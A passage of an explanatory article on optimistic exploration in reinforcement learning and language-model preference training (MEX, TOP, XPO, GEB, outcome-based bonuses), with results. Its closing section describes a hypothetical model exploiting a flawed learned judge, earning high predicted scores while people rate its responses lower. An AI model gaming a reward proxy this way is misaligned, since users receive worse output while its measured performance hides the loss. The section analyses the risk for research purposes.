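| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| A, B, D | 0.5 | 0.475 |

After three tries, C looks worse than A even though the agent has never tried C, so the agent takes A forever and loses 0.3 per step. With a separate entry for each option, C's estimate would have stayed at 1 until the agent tried it.

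Training also adjusts the weights without ever deleting a hypothesis, so a later adjustment can bring back a prediction that earlier data contradicted. If the agent in the example trained only on its newest result, trying B would lower its estimate for A from 0.5 to about 0.23, even though it had already measured A correctly. The error bounds for finite classes do not apply here because they rely on each contradiction permanently removing a hypothesis.

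### Bonuses and ensembles

Since high starting values wear off, many methods keep adding optimism during training. For finite MDPs, a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries is enough. But an agent that sees camera images may never meet the same state twice, which would make its counts uninformative, so designers replace the count with a measure of novelty.

One such measure uses a second network, trained to reproduce the output of a fixed random network. Its errors are small on inputs like those it was trained on and usually larger on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a bonus. Another measure, the elliptical bonus, describes each situation by a list of features and compares it with all earlier lists. In a standard version, if the agent has seen the features (1, 0) nine times, the bonus for those features is 0.32, while the bonus for (0, 1) is 1. An excellent option gets little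 bonus if its features resemble those of familiar options.

Adding a bonus to a reward estimate also does not correct errors in the estimate. Ma and Lee point out that even small errors can spread to the values of other states and cause unnecessary exploration, which is why EUBRL gives uncertain estimates less weight.

An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. They should agree where the agent has plenty of data but may disagree where it has little, so their disagreement can stand in for the width of a confidence interval. An optimistic agent adds a multiple of the disagreement to the average estimate. However, networks with the same design can all make the same mistake about an untried option, so their disagreement can be small even when the estimate is wrong.

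Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Maximize to Explore* that ensembles take a lot of computing time and have no guarantee beyond finite and linear problems. They add that nobody knows whether the popular curiosity bonuses are provably efficient with general networks.

### One objective for fit and reward

Their own method, MEX, uses neither. In each episode it chooses the hypothesis f that maximises

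V(f) − η · L(f),

where V(f) is the best value achievable under f, L(f) measures how badly f fits the data so far, and η is a fixed weight. It then follows the best policy under f. The idea is close to the reward-biased estimate of 1982, but Liu and colleagues prove a limit on regret, where Kumar and Becker had only a long-run guarantee.

With a very large η, MEX simply takes the best-fitting hypothesis, as certainty equivalence does. To see what a smaller η achieves, compare f with the truth, f*. Because f scored at least as high,

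V(f*) − V(f) ≤ η · (L(f*) − L(f)).

The truth is unlikely to fit much worse than f, and the likely gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. A small η therefore keeps MEX nearly optimistic. It must not be too small, or MEX would keep choosing attractive hypotheses that the data contradict. The best compromise for K episodes makes η proportional to 1/√K, which gives a regret of order

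√(d · K · log N)

for N hypotheses, ignoring other logarithms and factors that depend on the episode length. Here d limits how often a hypothesis that fits the old data can still be wrong about its own new path.

The proof requires the truth to be in the class and the agent to find the exact maximum, but training a neural network guarantees neither. The practical version also differs from the theory because Liu and colleagues found that rewarding high values directly could make training unstable. Their version without a model of the environment rewards only the amount by which the chosen action's value exceeds that of random actions.

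MEX was tested on simulated robots that received a reward only when they reached a target speed or position, with five runs per task. TD3, a standard method without a model, failed on many of these tasks, while MEX did much better. A model-based version of MEX also did better than MBPO, an existing method that differed from it only in lacking the reward term. This is fairly direct evidence that the bias towards favourable models helped.

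### Why many methods are pessimistic instead

TD3 is deliberately pessimistic because neural networks tend to overestimate values without being designed to. An agent usually values a state by the highest estimate among the available actions. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is more likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate averages about 5.15. The agent uses it to train its estimate for the previous state, where taking the highest estimate adds to the overestimate again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and fresh errors at every step, the estimates settle about 1.4 too high.

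Unlike the useful optimism in the proof, this overestimation depends on noise rather than on how little the agent has tried an action. Experience also corrects it poorly, because the agent tests each estimate against the reward it received plus its own estimate for the next state, which is inflated too.

TD3 trains two networks, called critics, to estimate values and uses the lower estimate. If the estimates are 7 and 9, TD3 uses 7. This limits overestimation but can stop the agent from trying a good action when the two estimates for it differ.

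Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that neither optimism nor pessimism is always better. They compared TD3 with OAC, which explores using an optimistic estimate, on simulated robots over ten runs of a million steps. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, OAC scored 11,723 and TD3 scored 9,566. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TD3 scored 3,390 and OAC scored 2,896.

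Their method, TOP, treats the choice between optimism and pessimism as a two-armed bandit problem. Before each episode, it picks either the average of the two critics or a pessimistic value slightly below the lower one (6.6 for estimates of 7 and 9). If the episode's reward is higher than the previous episode's, TOP becomes more likely to pick the same arm again. They count the average as optimistic because the critics tend to overestimate, so this optimism is milder than the kind a bonus provides.

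TOP scored 13,144 on HalfCheetah and 3,688 on Hopper. Part of its gain over TD3 came from critics that predict the whole distribution of future reward. TD3 with the same kind of critics but no switching scored 11,170 and 3,392. Over the course of training, TOP became more pessimistic on Hopper and more optimistic on Humanoid. On the four-legged Ant, it grew more pessimistic for the first half of training and then more optimistic.

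### An optimistic term in preference training

A language model writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more probable. A penalty of strength β keeps the trained model close to the original, called the reference model. Most methods of this kind explore only through the randomness of the model's own responses.

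Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be hopelessly slow. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one a very low probability. With constant probability, the usual method stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for

½ · e^(1/(8β))

rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. A small β is the interesting case, because it allows the model to learn responses that the reference model would hardly ever write.

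Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and let ref(y) be the reference model's. For the best model under the penalty, every response satisfies

V = r(y) − β · log(π(y) / ref(y)),

where r(y) is the response's reward and V is the best achievable value for the prompt, with the penalty included. DPO in effect uses the logarithm as its own estimate of reward. If a response has a reward of 0.5 and β is 0.1, giving it half its reference probability implies that V is 0.57, and giving it a tenth implies 0.73. A model that makes typical responses less probable is therefore acting as if something better were available.

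The extra term does this. In each round XPO compares a response from the current model with one from the reference model, then trains on all the comparisons while lowering the probability of the reference responses. Xie and colleagues justify the term with the argument for unrefuted optimism, that "one of two good things can happen": a large reward or useful information.

They prove that XPO's shortfall shrinks roughly as

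√(C · log N / T)

after T rounds with N candidate models. C, the coverability, measures how well a single distribution could cover all the responses that the candidates might write. In the example with two responses it is at most 2, however small β is, so XPO avoids the exponential delay.

The full bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. It arises because judges almost always prefer a much better response, so it is hard to infer from their choices how much better it is. The bound also assumes that the best model is among the candidates and that XPO minimises its objective exactly. Xie and colleagues say that earlier methods with this kind of optimism, including MEX, are intractable in general. XPO's objective is easier to train on, but they expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks.

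The XPO experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in three large batches. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO, which lacks XPO's optimism term. Separate runs can differ by 3 or 4 points on such benchmarks, so these gains could be due to chance.

### A bonus that changes nothing

Two methods published at about the same time, SELM and VPO, also added optimistic terms to preference training. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind them. In that theory, the reward model is trained with a bonus that grows with the best achievable value. But comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so training can increase the bonus by adding the same amount to the reward of every response, which leaves the trained language model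 unchanged.

Li and colleagues prove that the theoretical bonus has no effect under the usual penalty. In their tests, both models got exactly the same scores with the bonus as without it. Under other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already writes often. The approximations that SELM, VPO and XPO use in practice avoid the problem.

Their alternative, GEB, raises a response's probability more strongly the rarer the response is under the reference model. They call this condition optimism, but it is weaker than the condition in the original argument because it determines where the model explores without ensuring that its estimates are at least as high as the best achievable value.

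In the clearest test, Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the 5,000 that their reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, with a program checking the answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
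| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| GEB, weakest of three versions | 92.8 | 64.6 | 28.2 |
| GEB, strongest of three versions | 93.0 | 65.8 | 29.5 |

These gains are larger than those on ordinary chat prompts, where GEB raised Llama's win rate against the original model from 73.1 to between 74.3 and 75.0 per cent. The difference is consistent with exploration helping most when good responses are rare. The bonus had to be between a millionth and a hundredth of the main training objective, because a larger one interfered with learning from the comparisons.

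### Counting answers instead of responses

A mathematics problem can have very many written solutions but only a few plausible final answers. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so they could count how often the model gave each answer, as UCB1 counts how often each slot machine is played. They give a bonus of 1/√N to an answer that the model has already given N times.

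The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 7,500 questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, trained on a harder set of 3,840, with three runs of each. The baseline was GRPO, a standard method that compares the reward of each response with the average for the same question. After enough training, GRPO had solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained model solved with the same number of attempts.

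Shared weights explain this result. When every response to a question is wrong, GRPO gets no signal from that question, so training on it alone would leave the model's answers unchanged. But as training made the model more likely to give the right answers to questions it had already solved, its answers to the unsolved ones became less varied too. In the small network described earlier, results for A, B and D also changed the estimate for C through shared weights.

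The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their test results. UCB1 returns to options that look poor because its estimates of random rewards might be wrong. Here a checker marks each answer right or wrong, so one try is enough to refute a wrong one. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating answers already known to be wrong hurts performance on new questions.

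Song and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. This version beat GRPO on the tests with both models. They tested only single questions with checkable answers, but they expect exploration to matter even more in tasks with several rounds of interaction.

When answers are too varied to count, researchers have looked for other signs of novelty or uncertainty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes an elliptical bonus from the model's internal activity and adds it to the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) varies the strength of exploration from token to token, so that a model describing an image explores more where it is uncertain. According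 to *LAD* (2026), many optimistic methods need additional models or computationally intensive uncertainty estimates. Its method trains the language model to spread its probability over responses according to how much better than average they are, which preserves variety without estimating uncertainty.

### When the reward is also an estimate

In the mathematics experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one. In the chat experiments of Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues, a neural network trained to predict human preferences scored the responses, so the argument for optimism guarantees at most a high score from that network there.

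Suppose people would rate one kind of response at 0.3 and another at 0.7, but the judge wrongly gives the first kind 0.9. An optimistic agent tries the first kind, receives the predicted 0.9, and continues. It loses nothing in measured reward but loses 0.4 each time in people's own ratings. More scores from the same judge cannot refute the hypothesis that people like these responses.

Optimistic exploration may increase this risk because it leads the model towards responses that the reference model rarely writes, and the judge may have seen few of these. A stronger penalty β keeps the model closer to responses that the reference model often writes, but XPO's main advantage is that it works when β is small.

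Scoring responses with a second judge can reveal part of the problem. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one version of GEB beat DPO in measured reward and win rate on held-out prompts, but it scored 24.9 to DPO's 25.7 when GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2. The difference is small and may be due to chance, and GPT-4's judgements only approximate what people want. To refute a false hypothesis about people's preferences, the agent needs new judgements from people on the unusual responses it has learned to write.
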